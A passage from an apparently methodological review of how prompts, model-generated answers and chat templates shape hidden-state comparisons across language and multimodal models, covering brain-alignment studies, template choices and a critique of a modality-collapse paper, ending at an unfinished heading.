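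## What changes when states are taken from the model's own answer?

When researchers average hidden states over the tokens a model generates, the prompt affects the average both by changing the hidden states directly and by changing which words the model writes. These two effects can push in opposite directions. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) found that the cue "see" made a text-only model's input states less similar to those of a vision model, but its answer states more similar.

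### From input states to answer states

Most of the hidden states discussed so far, including those that TaskVICL used for retrieval, came from a single pass over the input, before the model had written anything. To produce an answer, the model runs again for each new token. The new token joins the sequence and can draw on the picture, the request and every word already written. For a picture x and a prompt p,

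answer: a = g(x, p)

answer states: h = f(x, p, a)

Answer tokens come after the entire input, so the request can affect their hidden states wherever it is placed. Image tokens are usually unaffected if the request comes after the picture.

Suppose a model is given a photograph of a dog on a beach. When asked for a description, it writes "A dog is running along a beach", and when asked for the main colour, it writes "Beige". Even if the model had encoded the photograph identically both times, the averaged hidden states would differ, because one average is taken over a sentence about a dog and the other over a single colour word.

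Apart from rounding differences, a causal model computes the same hidden states for an answer whether it generates the answer itself or a researcher feeds the finished answer back in after the same input. Researchers can therefore edit an answer and measure its states again.

### "See" and "hear" in a text-only model

Wang and colleagues gave text-only Qwen3 models captions of pictures and sounds. Some prompts asked the model to imagine what it would be like to see what the caption described, some to hear it, and some named no sense. The team then computed two averages over all layers:

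single pass: z = (1 / Lt) · Σ_ℓ Σᵢ h_ℓ(i), for i from 0 to t

generated: z = (1 / L(t + T)) · Σ_ℓ Σᵢ h_ℓ(i), for i from t to t + T

where h_ℓ(i) is the state of token i at layer ℓ, L is the number of layers, t is the final input position, and T is the number of generated tokens. The second divisor also counts input tokens that the sum leaves out, but this changes only the vector's length, which cosines ignore.

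The original pictures went to DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, and the original sounds went to BEATs, an encoder trained only on natural sounds. The team measured how often the language model and the encoder agreed about which items were most alike:

alignment = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

N(i) contains the k captions whose vectors are closest to that of caption i, and N′(i) contains the k items whose pictures or sounds are closest to item i in the encoder. With k = 10, an item contributes 0.3 if its two sets share three neighbours. For 1,024 pictures, two unrelated arrangements would score about 0.01.

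Continuing each caption for 128 tokens gave higher alignment than a single pass, even without a cue. The table shows how much the cues added to alignment in Qwen3-32B, compared with the same kind of state without a cue.

| States and cue | Alignment with the vision encoder | Alignment with the audio encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, "see" | Higher | Lower |
| Generated, "hear" | Lower | Higher |
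| Single pass, either cue | Lower | Lower |

The drop in the single-pass states may occur because the average includes the prompt's own tokens, whose states are the same for every caption. A longer prompt gives these tokens more weight in the average.

The generated text shows how the cue helped. One caption was about nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a species of lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the "see" cue, the model wrote about rice, egg and toppings, and the neighbours were other foods.

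The cue could also introduce mistakes. Without it, the model correctly explained that a "MOLA map of Suess" was a topographic map of Mars. With it, the model speculated about Narnia and Dr. Seuss, and the caption shared fewer neighbours with the picture.

A generic verb may also favour one sense. "Describe" produced higher alignment than "imagine", and its no-cue states lay more evenly between the "see" and "hear" states. But with both verbs, the no-cue states at most model sizes were closer to "see" than to "hear", even when the captions described sounds. The experiment used captions, so an audio model that receives the actual sound might behave differently.

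### How much depends on the words

Alignment rose with the length of the answer up to 256 tokens. At 32 or 64 tokens, the model often did little more than restate the request, and at 512 tokens alignment could fall as the text drifted off the subject. At 256 tokens, both cues gave higher alignment with both encoders than the no-cue prompt did. Wang and colleagues suggest that a description of how something looks can also help match sounds, since barking and snoring have visible sources.

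The team then had a model rewrite the answers without sensory words, and alignment fell for both encoders. However, the rewriting also removed other details, so the drop can't be entirely due to the missing sensory words. In one example, a batter, a catcher and an umpire became "three individuals".

A second edit provides better evidence. When the team rewrote "see" answers as "hear" answers, alignment moved towards the audio encoder, and rewriting in the other direction moved it towards the vision encoder. This suggests that much of the cue's effect comes through the words of the answer.

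The words also have to fit the scene. Adding ten random visual attributes to each caption lowered alignment with the vision encoder, and replacing the caption with those attributes lowered it further. The cue worked much better as an instruction than in a phrase such as "they imagined seeing", probably because the instruction made the model write a different kind of text.

### Predicting brain activity from answers

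Two studies used answer states to predict brain activity in people looking at pictures or films. Both used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small volumes of the brain called voxels. For each voxel, the researchers trained a linear model to predict activity from the language model's averaged states. They then computed

normalized alignment = r / c

where r is the correlation between predicted and measured activity, and c estimates how well activity in other participants predicts it. If r is 0.15 and c is 0.20, the score is 0.75.

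Oota, Jindal and colleagues (2025) reported the picture study in *Correlating Instruction-Tuning (in Multi-Modal Models) with Vision-Language Processing (in the Brain)*. Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025) reported the film study in *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs*.

| | Picture study | Film study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 4 |
| Training data | 9,000 photographs per participant | 11,017 scans, 1.49 seconds apart |
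| Test data | 1,000 photographs seen by all | A film not used in training |
| Instructions | 10 | 13 for video, 5 for audio |
| Instruction-tuned models | InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl and IDEFICS | Six video models and two audio models |
| States | Average over output tokens | Average over output tokens |

In the picture study, the three models scored about 0.8 in brain regions that respond to places and 0.6 in early visual areas. Across the visual cortex, they did significantly better than the same models with random weights and better than ViT-H, an image-only model. They did about as well as CLIP's text encoder, which received human-written captions.

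In the film study, the video models scored about 9 percent higher than multimodal models that could follow a prompt but had no instruction tuning, about 15 percent higher than other multimodal models, and about 20 percent higher than models of video or sound alone. The two audio models did worse than several of these baselines across the whole brain, and their advantages were mainly in the auditory cortex and one language region.

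Differences in training data and design could explain some of these gaps. The film study therefore also compared Qwen-2.5-VL and InternVL with their versions from before instruction tuning, using the prompt "Describe the video". Both tuned versions did better at every layer. Results for text-only models conflict, according to *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026), which cites a reading experiment where instruction tuning gave no advantage.

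### How much the instructions differed

Both studies mapped which instruction best predicted each voxel. In the picture study, the caption request did best in regions associated with bodies, places and faces in two of the three models. The question about the dominant colour did best in early visual areas, also in two models.

The leading instructions for Qwen-2.5-VL in three higher-level regions in the film study are shown below. If all 13 instructions were equally good, each would win about 7.7 percent of the voxels.

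| Region | Most voxels | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Angular gyrus | Storyline, 20.3% | Number of people and their actions, 14.8% |
| Posterior cingulate cortex | Storyline, 28.3% | Location, 11.3% |
| Middle frontal gyrus | Emotions, 26.4% | Number of people and their actions, 20.1% |

For the audio models, captioning and identifying sounds did best in the auditory cortex, while a request for a detailed description did best in some higher-level regions.

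These percentages count the voxels in which an instruction beat the others, and don't measure the size of its advantage. An instruction that beat the others by 0.001 in every voxel would score 100 percent.

A better indication of size comes from comparing the predictions of two instructions:

shared = score A + score B − score of A and B together

In the picture study, the shared part for InstructBLIP ranged from 0.289 for the questions about colour and food to 0.446 for the caption and "What is in this image?" Oota and colleagues found that most of what could be predicted with one instruction could also be predicted with another, and they suggest that a caption covers the more specific requests.

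In the film study, the effect of choosing one instruction over another depended heavily on which two were compared. Asking for the main events and asking for a detailed description shared 90.69 percent of the explained activity, while asking for a list of objects and asking for a step-by-step description of the activity shared only 47.03 percent. Average alignment for Qwen-2.5-VL was also substantially higher with instructions (0.746) than without a prompt (0.639).

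The film study also tested whether instructions with similar wording led to similar hidden states. At layer 25 of Qwen-2.5-VL, the correlation was 0.78 before instruction tuning but only 0.14, and not significant, afterward. Oota and colleagues conclude that the tuned model organizes its states by task. The evidence is thin, since the agreement between the states' grouping and the team's task categories scored only 0.042, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

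### Perception or the content of the answer?

Participants watched the pictures and films without receiving any of these instructions, so the brain data were the same in every comparison. If the storyline instruction gives the best prediction of a region's activity, the states from those answers varied in a way that matched that activity. The match could come from what the model extracted from the film or from what it then wrote, and it doesn't show that the region was working out the storyline.

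Some answers contained material that the model couldn't have perceived. The film study used clips of only 1.49 seconds (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026, *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing*). Yet Qwen-2.5-VL, given a bar scene from *The Wolf of Wall Street* and the storyline instruction, named the film and summarized the main character's career. For the same scene, LLaVA-NeXT-Video told the story of an investor who predicted a financial crisis, and VideoChat-R1 identified the film as *The Hangover*.

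The audio model Kimi-Audio produced contradictory answers about the same sound. Its caption described a man speaking loudly, but its answer to a prompt about sound events was that there was no speech. An average of the hidden states over either answer would reflect that answer's wording, regardless of what the model had encoded about the sound.

The result for CLIP's text encoder also supports the explanation based on answer content. If human captions alone can predict visual activity about as well as the multimodal models' answer states, a good written description may be enough to achieve most of the score.

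Some evidence counts against this explanation. In the picture study, LLaMA-2, a text-only language model, received the captions and scored only about as well as the image-only ViT-H. The multimodal models might therefore have contributed visual information that captions lack. But the comparison is inconclusive because LLaMA-2 is a different model and received human captions instead of the multimodal models' own answers.

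Other controls are less useful for this question. InstructBLIP did worse with an empty prompt than with an instruction, but in this model the prompt can change both the image vectors and the answer. Without a picture, InstructBLIP scored below the version with random weights, which was almost inevitable because an answer written without a picture can't vary with the picture the participant saw.

When the prompt in the film study was made of "#" symbols, early layers predicted activity best across the brain, whereas with real instructions the best layer varied by region. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) used a broader set of controls to predict brain activity in people playing video games. Scrambled text, colour descriptions and scene descriptions generally did worse than the original task prompts, so the presence of text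 alone can't explain their advantage. The size of the effect depended on the model, and the controls don't isolate the effect of any one kind of content.

### Controls that would separate the two

The most direct control is to give the model its own answers as text, without the picture or film, and average the hidden states over the same answer tokens. If the storyline instruction still predicts the posterior cingulate cortex best, the words are enough to explain its advantage. Researchers can also calculate what the original states add:

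added by the original states = score of both together − score of the text-only states

Suppose the original states score 0.70, the text-only states 0.62, and both together 0.71. The original states then add 0.09 to the score of the text-only states alone. Neither brain study reports this comparison, although both use the same kind of calculation to compare instructions.

A complementary test would keep the picture and the instruction but replace the model's answer with a fixed caption. The same words would then follow every instruction, so any remaining difference in the states would have to come from the instructions' direct effect. However, a caption is an odd reply to "How many animals are there in the image?", and the mismatch could itself change the states.

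Researchers could also record the hidden state at the final input position, before the answer begins. That state precedes any generated words, though it may already reflect preparation for the first one. In *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026) compared text-only models, before and after they answered, with the brain activity of 170 people who were thinking of original uses for everyday objects. Before the answer, larger models and models with more original ideas better matched activity in a brain network linked to creativity, but these relationships weakened after the models had written their answers. The models' answers often included long passages of reasoning, while the participants gave short replies.

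Comparisons between instructions need a separate control for answer length. The video version of InstructBLIP wrote only "Restaurant" when asked where the bar scene took place, but a whole paragraph when asked for a detailed description. Since alignment in Qwen3 changed with length alone, a fair comparison would average over the same number of tokens for each instruction, or at least check whether longer answers predict brain activity better.

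## How should chat templates be handled when models are compared?

Researchers should give each model its own template if they want to learn how chat models represent an input in normal use. If they want to compare chat models with base models, which have had no chat training, plain text without a template is usually easier to defend. Researchers can also reduce the request to one minimal sentence, which limits the meaning their wording adds, but they must still decide whether to put that sentence in a template.

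| Policy | What stays the same | What can differ between models | Final input position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native template | Each chat model gets a familiar format | Markers, default system messages, number of tokens | The end of the template, often a different token in each family |
| No template | The text itself | How familiar the format is, and how the model divides the text into tokens | The last token of the researcher's text |
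| One minimal sentence | The researcher's wording, with little added meaning | Everything that a template adds, if there is one | Either of the above |

### Giving each model its own template

Chat models are trained on their native templates, which matters even when the models compared come from one family. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) compares four sizes of the same model, whose templates differ. With reasoning mode off, the templates of the two larger models end with an empty block where the reasoning would go, so the assistant's turn opens with 14 tokens instead of 10. Adding this block to the smaller models' template would have made the inputs match. But that pattern did not appear in the smaller models' instruction training, so the paper argues that adding it would have introduced a larger and less predictable difference than the one it removed.

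Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, used each model's native chat template to compare 36 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models captions of photographs that four people had viewed in a brain scanner, and put the words "Consider the image described by the following sentences" before each caption. They then used CKA to compare the last token's hidden states in every layer with the brain responses. Models that scored higher on a leaderboard of reasoning and knowledge tests matched the brain data better, with a correlation of 0.89.

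A template that shifts all of a model's states equally has no effect on this score, but one that moves the states of some captions closer together can change it. The correlation therefore reflects both the models and their templates.

In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) used native templates with three text-only chat models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B). They put all their instructions in one user message and wrote no system message. The text they wrote is therefore the same for each model, but Qwen2.5's template still adds its default system message, while Qwen3's adds none.

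Kong and Li trained a separate probe for each model on the hidden state at the final input position. The probe classified how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question, for instance whether it supports a claim or concerns a different question. In Qwen2.5, replacing the evidence with an omission marker lowered the probe's average accuracy across the labels from 0.659 to 0.320. Both versions used the same template, so the template can't have caused the drop.

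Comparing the three models with one another is harder. Their scores were almost identical, from 0.654 to 0.659, when every probe had the same penalty on large weights. When Kong and Li chose the penalty for each model from the training data, Qwen3 rose to 0.774, Qwen2.5 fell to 0.632 and Llama stayed at 0.654. A setting that is the same for every model may suit one of them better, and so can a prompt.

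Researchers can remove some of the differences between native templates. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same system message, "You are a helpful assistant.", in the templates of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Llama's template also inserts a preamble with dates. The paper excludes the preamble's tokens so that the system message's positions line up across models. If the preamble stays in the input, it can still affect the hidden states of later tokens.

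The final input position is harder to equalize. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026), a study of text embeddings, uses every template as released, so the final token is a line break after an empty reasoning block in Qwen3 and a line break after the word "assistant" in Qwen2.5. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that the number of template tokens differs between models, which can change the best position for extracting vectors. The last token has a similar function in each chat model because the answer starts after it, but the amount of fixed text between the request and that token varies. Counting from the end of the request would keep the distance constant but compare tokens with different functions.

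Comparing models with their native templates is therefore a good way to study chat models as people use them, but it gives weaker evidence that a difference comes from the models' weights alone.

### Leaving the template out

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, argue that plain text makes comparisons fairer when some models have chat training and others don't. They wanted to detect which of 305 language models were related, for example because one was fine-tuned from another. They gave each model 600 prompts, converted its written responses into vectors with a separate embedding model, and compressed these into one vector per model. A classifier then used the vectors to predict whether two models were related.

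For the chat models, prompts in the native template were compared with the same prompts as plain text. The table shows how often the classifier was right.

| Embedding model | With templates | Without templates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 91.9% | 93.0% |
| MPNet | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| BGE | 93.4% | 94.5% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to prompting chat and base models in the same way. But the gains are small. The test set was a fifth of the 83 related and 83 random pairs, or about 33 pairs, so each pair changes accuracy by about 3 percentage points, more than any of the gains. The results also varied by about 5 points between random seeds. Accuracy rose with all three embedding models, but these presumably processed the same responses, so the three increases are not independent evidence.

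Higher accuracy also doesn't establish that a format is fairer. When Wu and colleagues used strings of 100 random words as prompts, accuracy with the Qwen3 embeddings was 94.9 percent, higher than with either kind of ordinary prompt, but few people would conclude that random words are the fairest way to compare language models. Plain text may simply make chat models respond more like the base models they came from. This helps trace a model's ancestry, but it could hide the changes that someone studying chat training wants to measure.

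*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) left out chat templates because the models answered better without them. The team tested each of six chat models on 200 mathematics problems, after showing it one worked example, "What is 1+1?", and allowed 50 tokens for an answer in a fixed format.

| Model | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
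| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.5% | 2.5% |

The drop for Qwen3-8B amounts to a single question. The larger drops probably come more from the required answer format than from the mathematics. In a separate test on 10,000 questions, Westerhoff and colleagues also tried a prompt that presented the worked example as an earlier exchange in the conversation. With this prompt in its chat template, Qwen3-32B scored 51.4 percent, and 0.2 percent of its answers lacked the required format. With plain text, it scored 34.8 percent, and 38.6 percent of its answers lacked the format. For each of the other five models, the best prompt in a chat template scored within four points of plain text.

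A request that works well as plain text can work badly inside a chat template. Researchers could adapt the request to each format, but then the models would no longer receive the same text.

Wu and colleagues encode finished responses, and Westerhoff and colleagues count correct answers, so neither study directly measures what hidden states contain. A model that uses up its 50 tokens before giving an answer may still have had the relevant information in its hidden states. Pecher and colleagues found that probes could read the sentiment of a text from a model's hidden states even though the model almost never answered with a valid label.

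The best reason to extract hidden states from plain text, without a chat template, is that all models then process the same words, with no default system message and no markers that only some of them were trained on. Plain text suits questions about how training has changed the processing of ordinary text. But the final input position holds the end of the researcher's text, which may be a different word for every input. Ending every text with the same punctuation mark would reduce this problem. Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, can also split the same words differently, and some add a start marker even without a template.

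A less drastic change is enough for image tokens. If the image comes first in the user's turn, the template can usually affect them only through its opening markers and any system message, which caused most of the average shift that Abhinandan and colleagues measured. A researcher who studies image tokens could therefore keep the template and remove much of the text that differs between models by leaving the system message empty.

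### Reducing the request to one sentence

Singh and Chopra (2026) used minimal sentences to test whether text-only models arrange colours, tones, tastes and emotions as people do (*Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*). For a colour, the sentence was "The description of the color given as", followed by a code such as #9B081A. They recorded the last token's state in every layer and compared the distances between these states with human judgments of similarity. The match was generally weak in early layers, best in intermediate ones and weaker again later. It peaked earliest for taste, followed by pitch, colour and emotion.

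Singh and Chopra kept the sentences short to avoid adding meaning or encouraging task-specific reasoning, so that the states would mainly reflect the model's own encoding of the stimulus. This is sensible, since each extra word could influence the states. Short sentences also work for base models, which can continue them without having been trained on a chat format. They suit studies that test whether a pattern appears in several models when the wording does little to encourage it.

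A short sentence isn't necessarily neutral, though. Each of these sentences asks for or refers to a description, and the one for taste mentions the tongue. The emotion sentence is an instruction, "Describe the person who is feeling", while the others are fragments.

The sentences also end differently, and the method keeps the state of each sentence's last token. For every tone, that token belongs to "Hz". For a colour, it belongs to the end of the colour code, which gives the amount of blue. Early layers hold mostly information about the token itself, so their states at this position would be nearly identical for all tones but would differ between colours according to the last characters of the code. Some of the difference between the pitch and colour results could therefore come from how the sentences end. A chat template would give all four kinds of sentence the same final token, but it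 would also add more text.

As a check, Singh and Chopra had models complete the sentences. The completions for #9B081A included "dark red" and "maroon", which is good evidence that the models could interpret the code. Another short sentence might still have produced a different geometry, and Singh and Chopra call for tests under other prompting conditions.

### Base models and their chat versions

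The hardest comparison is between a base model and its chat version, because no input suits both equally well. A base model is trained to continue text and may not have learned the template's markers. The table shows three ways to pair the inputs, each with its own problem.

| Base model receives | Chat model receives | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Chat template | The training and the format change together |
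| Chat template | Chat template | The base model may not understand the markers |
| Plain text | Plain text | The chat model is outside its usual format |

*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) takes the second option. It tests the base and chat versions of LLaDA and Dream, two models that write by filling in masked words, and gives both versions of each model the same template. The template text differs between LLaDA and Dream because only Dream's template inserts a default system message. The paper also adds a marker that opens the model's reasoning for the mathematics tasks but not the programming tasks, so the end of the input depends on the task as well as the model.

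The brain survey may have the same problem. Shen and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B matched the brain data better than the base Llama-3.1-8B, and suggest some kinds of fine-tuning make representations more brain-like. According to their methods, every model received the captions in a chat template. If that includes the base model, its lower score could partly come from the template's unfamiliar markers.

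The final input position is especially risky when a template is used, because it holds one of the template's own tokens, and a base model may have learned little about what that token means. The tokens of the text or image itself are safer under a causal mask, because the only template tokens that can affect them are those that come before them.

The problem is smaller when both versions have already been trained on the template. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* uses the same template for each model before and after reinforcement learning, so template differences between model sizes don't affect that comparison. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* makes use of the template's fixed text. In a given model, the tokens before the user's message have the same states whatever the user writes, so if these states differ between a chat model and a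 fine-tuned version of it, the difference must come from the fine-tuning.

### Switching templates and system messages as an experiment

Researchers can also change the template and measure the effect. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) did this with the base and chat versions of eight text-only models. The prompts invited the models to talk about themselves, and another language model judged whether each response contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" or a claim of experience such as "I feel".

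| Type of response | Base model, plain text | Chat model, plain text | Chat model, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claim of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

With plain text, the chat models gave disclaimers 24 percentage points more often than the base models, and the template added another 17. Comparing only the first and last columns could lead readers to attribute all 41 points to training. The same comparison would be even more misleading for claims of experience. The rate seems to fall from 5.5 to 1 percent, but with plain text the chat models made such claims almost three times as often as the base models.

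Maczan's design has no condition in which base models receive the template. With that condition, one could calculate

interaction = (chat with template − chat without) − (base with template − base without)

If the template also raised the base models' disclaimer rate by 5 points, the interaction would be 17 − 5 = 12 points, which would be the part of the template's effect that depends on chat training. This test might not be possible for every model, because the disclaimer rate would mean little if a base model responded to the template with gibberish.

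Maczan made a similar comparison inside the models. For each condition, he averaged the middle-layer states over the responses. He then drew a line from the base model's average, b, to the average of the chat model with its template, c, and located the average of the chat model with plain text, p, along it. As a projection, this position is

position = (p − b) · (c − b) / ‖c − b‖²

where 0 means the base model and 1 means the chat model with its template. The mean position was 0.38, and p lay between the other two in all eight models. So the change from base to chat weights accounted for about 38 percent of the distance along the line, and adding the template accounted for the rest.

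This calculation makes sense because a chat model starts from its base model's weights, so their hidden states are roughly comparable number by number. That would not be true of unrelated models such as Qwen and Llama. The calculation also ignores movement away from the line. If b is (0, 0) and c is (10, 0), then p has the position 0.38 whether it is (3.8, 0) or (3.8, 6). The models also wrote different responses in each condition, so some of the distance comes from the words. Maczan treats the result only as supporting evidence.

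Maczan also tested whether a simple shift of the hidden states could replace the template. In three chat models, Maczan added twice the average difference between states with and without a disclaimer to the middle-layer state at every generated token. With plain text, this raised the disclaimer rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 33 to 53 percent, compared with 52 percent for the template. The other two models also matched or exceeded their rates with the template. This is consistent with Cheng and Kriegeskorte's finding that changing the prompt mainly shifts all states in the same direction. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, where a random vector of the same length lowered the disclaimer rate by 25 points. The experiment also looked at only one kind of behaviour, so the template may have other effects.

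In *From Direction to Magnitude*, Castillo, Torres Yévenes and Lanas (2026) varied the system message instead. One version gave the model a specific identity, another described a generic assistant at the same length, and a third was a 26-token baseline. Matching the lengths of the first two helps separate the effect of content from the effect of length. They tested four models and compared the shapes of the paths the hidden states followed as each model generated text.

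In the base version of Gemma-4-E4B, the directions of the states were enough to distinguish the identity message (p = 0.002). In the chat version they were not (p = 0.439), but there was a borderline difference when the measure also included the states' lengths (p = 0.042). Because cosines ignore length, a researcher who used only them might conclude that the system message mattered in the base model and had no effect in the chat version.

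Castillo and colleagues also ran a control in which the models processed fixed text instead of writing their own. Based on this control, they attribute about 30 percent of the original difference in cosine to the prompt itself. Much of the rest probably came from the different words the models wrote under each system message.

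## Does the neutral-prompt justification hold in a published comparison of five models?

The justification holds for only some of the comparison's conclusions. In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, Billa used minimal prompts so that no single task would shape the hidden states. The prompts can't explain the results from the encoders and adapters, and they probably don't explain the contrast between two vision models that received the same text. But they could have affected the comparison of two speech models, the gap between a probe and a model's own answers, and especially the measured distance between multimodal states and text states.

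### Five models and their inputs

Billa wanted to explain why multimodal models fail at apparently easy tasks, such as counting objects. Billa proposed that the necessary information reaches the last layer of the language model, but that a model trained mainly on text can't use it.

| Model | Encoder | Text given with the input |
|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | Whisper, trained to transcribe speech | Chat template only, with a placeholder for the audio |
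| Qwen2-Audio | Whisper | "Describe this audio." |
| LLaVA | CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions | "Describe this image.", after the image |
| Prismatic-D | DINOv2, trained only on images | "Describe this image." in the Vicuna template |
| Prismatic-S | SigLIP, trained to match pictures with captions | "Describe this image." in the Vicuna template |
| Text baselines (Llama-3.1-8B and Vicuna-7B) | None | Only the transcript or caption, with no request or template |

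Billa recorded vectors at four hook points: the encoder's output, the adapter's output, layer 16 of the language model and its final layer. Inside the language model, Billa averaged the hidden states over all positions, including those of the template and any request. Billa trained a new linear probe for each attribute and hook point on 80 percent of the examples, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with five random seeds.

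The appendix describes the input as a "minimal, task-neutral prompt" that avoids biasing the hidden states toward any downstream task. None of the requests names an attribute that Billa probed, but the models didn't all receive the same kind of input.

### Information that a text-trained model can't use

Billa measures how much information a model can use with a quantity from communication theory called generalized mutual information. In simplified notation, it is

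accessible = average of [log q(y | z, c) − log (average of q(y | z′, c))]

where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token y, z is the representation of the picture or sound, z′ is a random alternative, and c is the text context.

Suppose that half of a set of recordings are angry and half are calm. If the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.8 for the matching recordings and 0.2 for the others, the accessible information is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If it gives both words a probability of 0.5 for every recording, the result is 0, even if a probe can separate the recordings perfectly. (The printed formula draws alternatives only from inputs with the same correct answer, which can never give a positive result. Billa's explanation in words describes random alternatives, as in this example.)

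The prompt is part of c, so the amount of accessible information depends on both the model and the prompt. For example, a model might be able to use a speaker's tone of voice when asked about emotion but not when asked to transcribe the sentence.

Billa then derives a limit on how much less the model can use from a picture or sound than from text:

difference ≤ (1 + e^(LD)) · L · W

L is the most the log probability can change when the representation moves by one unit, and D is the largest distance between two representations. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the representations in one set would have to move to match the other set. Billa acknowledges that the term in brackets can be so large that the limit rules out almost nothing, and therefore uses the product L · W to rank the models.

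### Before the language model

Some of the largest losses happen between the encoder's output and the adapter's, before the text joins the input. For example, on CREMA-D, a collection of short sentences spoken by 91 actors, speaker-identification accuracy in Ultravox fell from .508 at the encoder to .196 at the adapter and .137 at the language model's final layer.

So 31 of the 37 percentage points were lost before the prompt or the language model could have any effect. This counts against Billa's conclusion that the failure lies in decoding rather than encoding, at least for speaker identity in Ultravox. In one passage, Billa also calls the final accuracy chance level, but chance among 91 speakers is about 1 percent.

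Another result from this stage supports Billa more clearly. For each model, Billa found the direction in which the adapter's outputs varied most, and calculated

alignment = variance of text states in that direction / variance of adapter outputs in that direction

The result was 0.034 for Prismatic-D and 0.83 for Prismatic-S. The image vectors in this comparison came from before the prompt, and both models had the same text baseline, so the difference is good evidence that an encoder trained with captions produces vectors whose main variation is more like that of text.

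### Two models with the same prompt

The two Prismatic models use the same language model, adapter design, training recipe, request and template, and differ only in their encoders, so they give the safest comparison inside the language model. The table shows how probe accuracy changed from the adapter to the final layer on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs.

| Attribute | Prismatic-D | Prismatic-S |
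|---|---|---|
| Lexical content | .637 to .664 | .657 to .663 |
| Object category | .792 to .792 | .804 to .819 |
| Broader category | .832 to .839 | .832 to .851 |
| Number of objects | .594 to .614 | .598 to .647 |
| Object size | .679 to .688 | .669 to .699 |
| Spatial spread | .465 to .487 | .459 to .481 |

Prismatic-S gained more accuracy than Prismatic-D on four of the six attributes, but the differences were small. The largest was for the number of objects, where Prismatic-S gained 4.9 percentage points and Prismatic-D gained 2.0. The standard deviations across random seeds were mostly between 0.5 and 2 points. Prismatic-D didn't lose accuracy on any attribute, so "collapse" is too strong for this model. Billa describes the result for vision as stagnation.

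The comparison also doesn't support the claim that caption-trained encoders have already discarded information that captions lack. At the encoder, Prismatic-S and Prismatic-D scored .594 and .581 for the number of objects, .654 and .667 for their size, and .478 and .470 for their spatial spread. Perhaps the difference would be larger for texture or depth, as Billa suggests for purely perceptual attributes.

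Giving both models the same prompt doesn't make that prompt neutral. The prompt "Describe this image." could draw more from SigLIP's caption-like features than from DINOv2's features, and asking how many objects the image contains might change the difference between the two encoders. The result therefore shows how they differ under this one prompt.

### Speaker identity in the two speech models

The speech models show a much larger loss, but their inputs differed. The table gives the accuracy of the speaker probes on CREMA-D and on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings.

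| Dataset and model | Adapter | Layer 16 | Final layer | Share kept from adapter to final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, Ultravox | .605 | .628 | .556 | 92% |
| LibriSpeech, Qwen2-Audio | .961 | .665 | .589 | 61% |
| CREMA-D, Ultravox | .196 | .204 | .137 | 70% |
| CREMA-D, Qwen2-Audio | .816 | .725 | .556 | 68% |

In both models, the speaker became harder to identify while lexical content became easier to decode. On LibriSpeech, lexical accuracy rose from .279 to .535 in Ultravox and from .242 to .471 in Qwen2-Audio. Ultravox showed this pattern without receiving a request, so "Describe this audio." isn't necessary for it. This supports Billa's neutral-prompt justification, although both models' inputs included a chat template.

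It is harder to explain why Qwen2-Audio lost 37 percentage points on LibriSpeech while Ultravox lost 5. The request could have contributed to this difference, since its tokens are included in the average for Qwen2-Audio. If it came before the audio, it could also have changed the audio tokens, but the appendix doesn't give the order. The two models also differ in their language models and training, and Qwen2-Audio had much more accuracy to lose. They kept similar shares of their speaker accuracy on CREMA-D, so the request probably doesn't fully explain the difference on LibriSpeech.

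The full table shows a 39 percent drop in speaker accuracy for Qwen2-Audio, but Billa attributes that drop to Ultravox and says that Ultravox has both the largest value of L · W and the largest loss.

| Model | L · W | Change in accuracy from adapter to final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | 162 | Speaker on LibriSpeech, down 8% |
| Prismatic-S | 53.7 | Object category, up 2% |
| Prismatic-D | 20.2 | Object category, unchanged |
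| Qwen2-Audio | 19.1 | Speaker on LibriSpeech, down 39% |
| LLaVA | 13.4 | Object category, up 5% |

On this dataset, the model with by far the largest L · W lost relatively little speaker accuracy, and one of the models with the smallest L · W lost the most. Even if the prompts had no effect, these figures would not support using L · W to predict which models lose the most.

### An emotion probe without an emotion question

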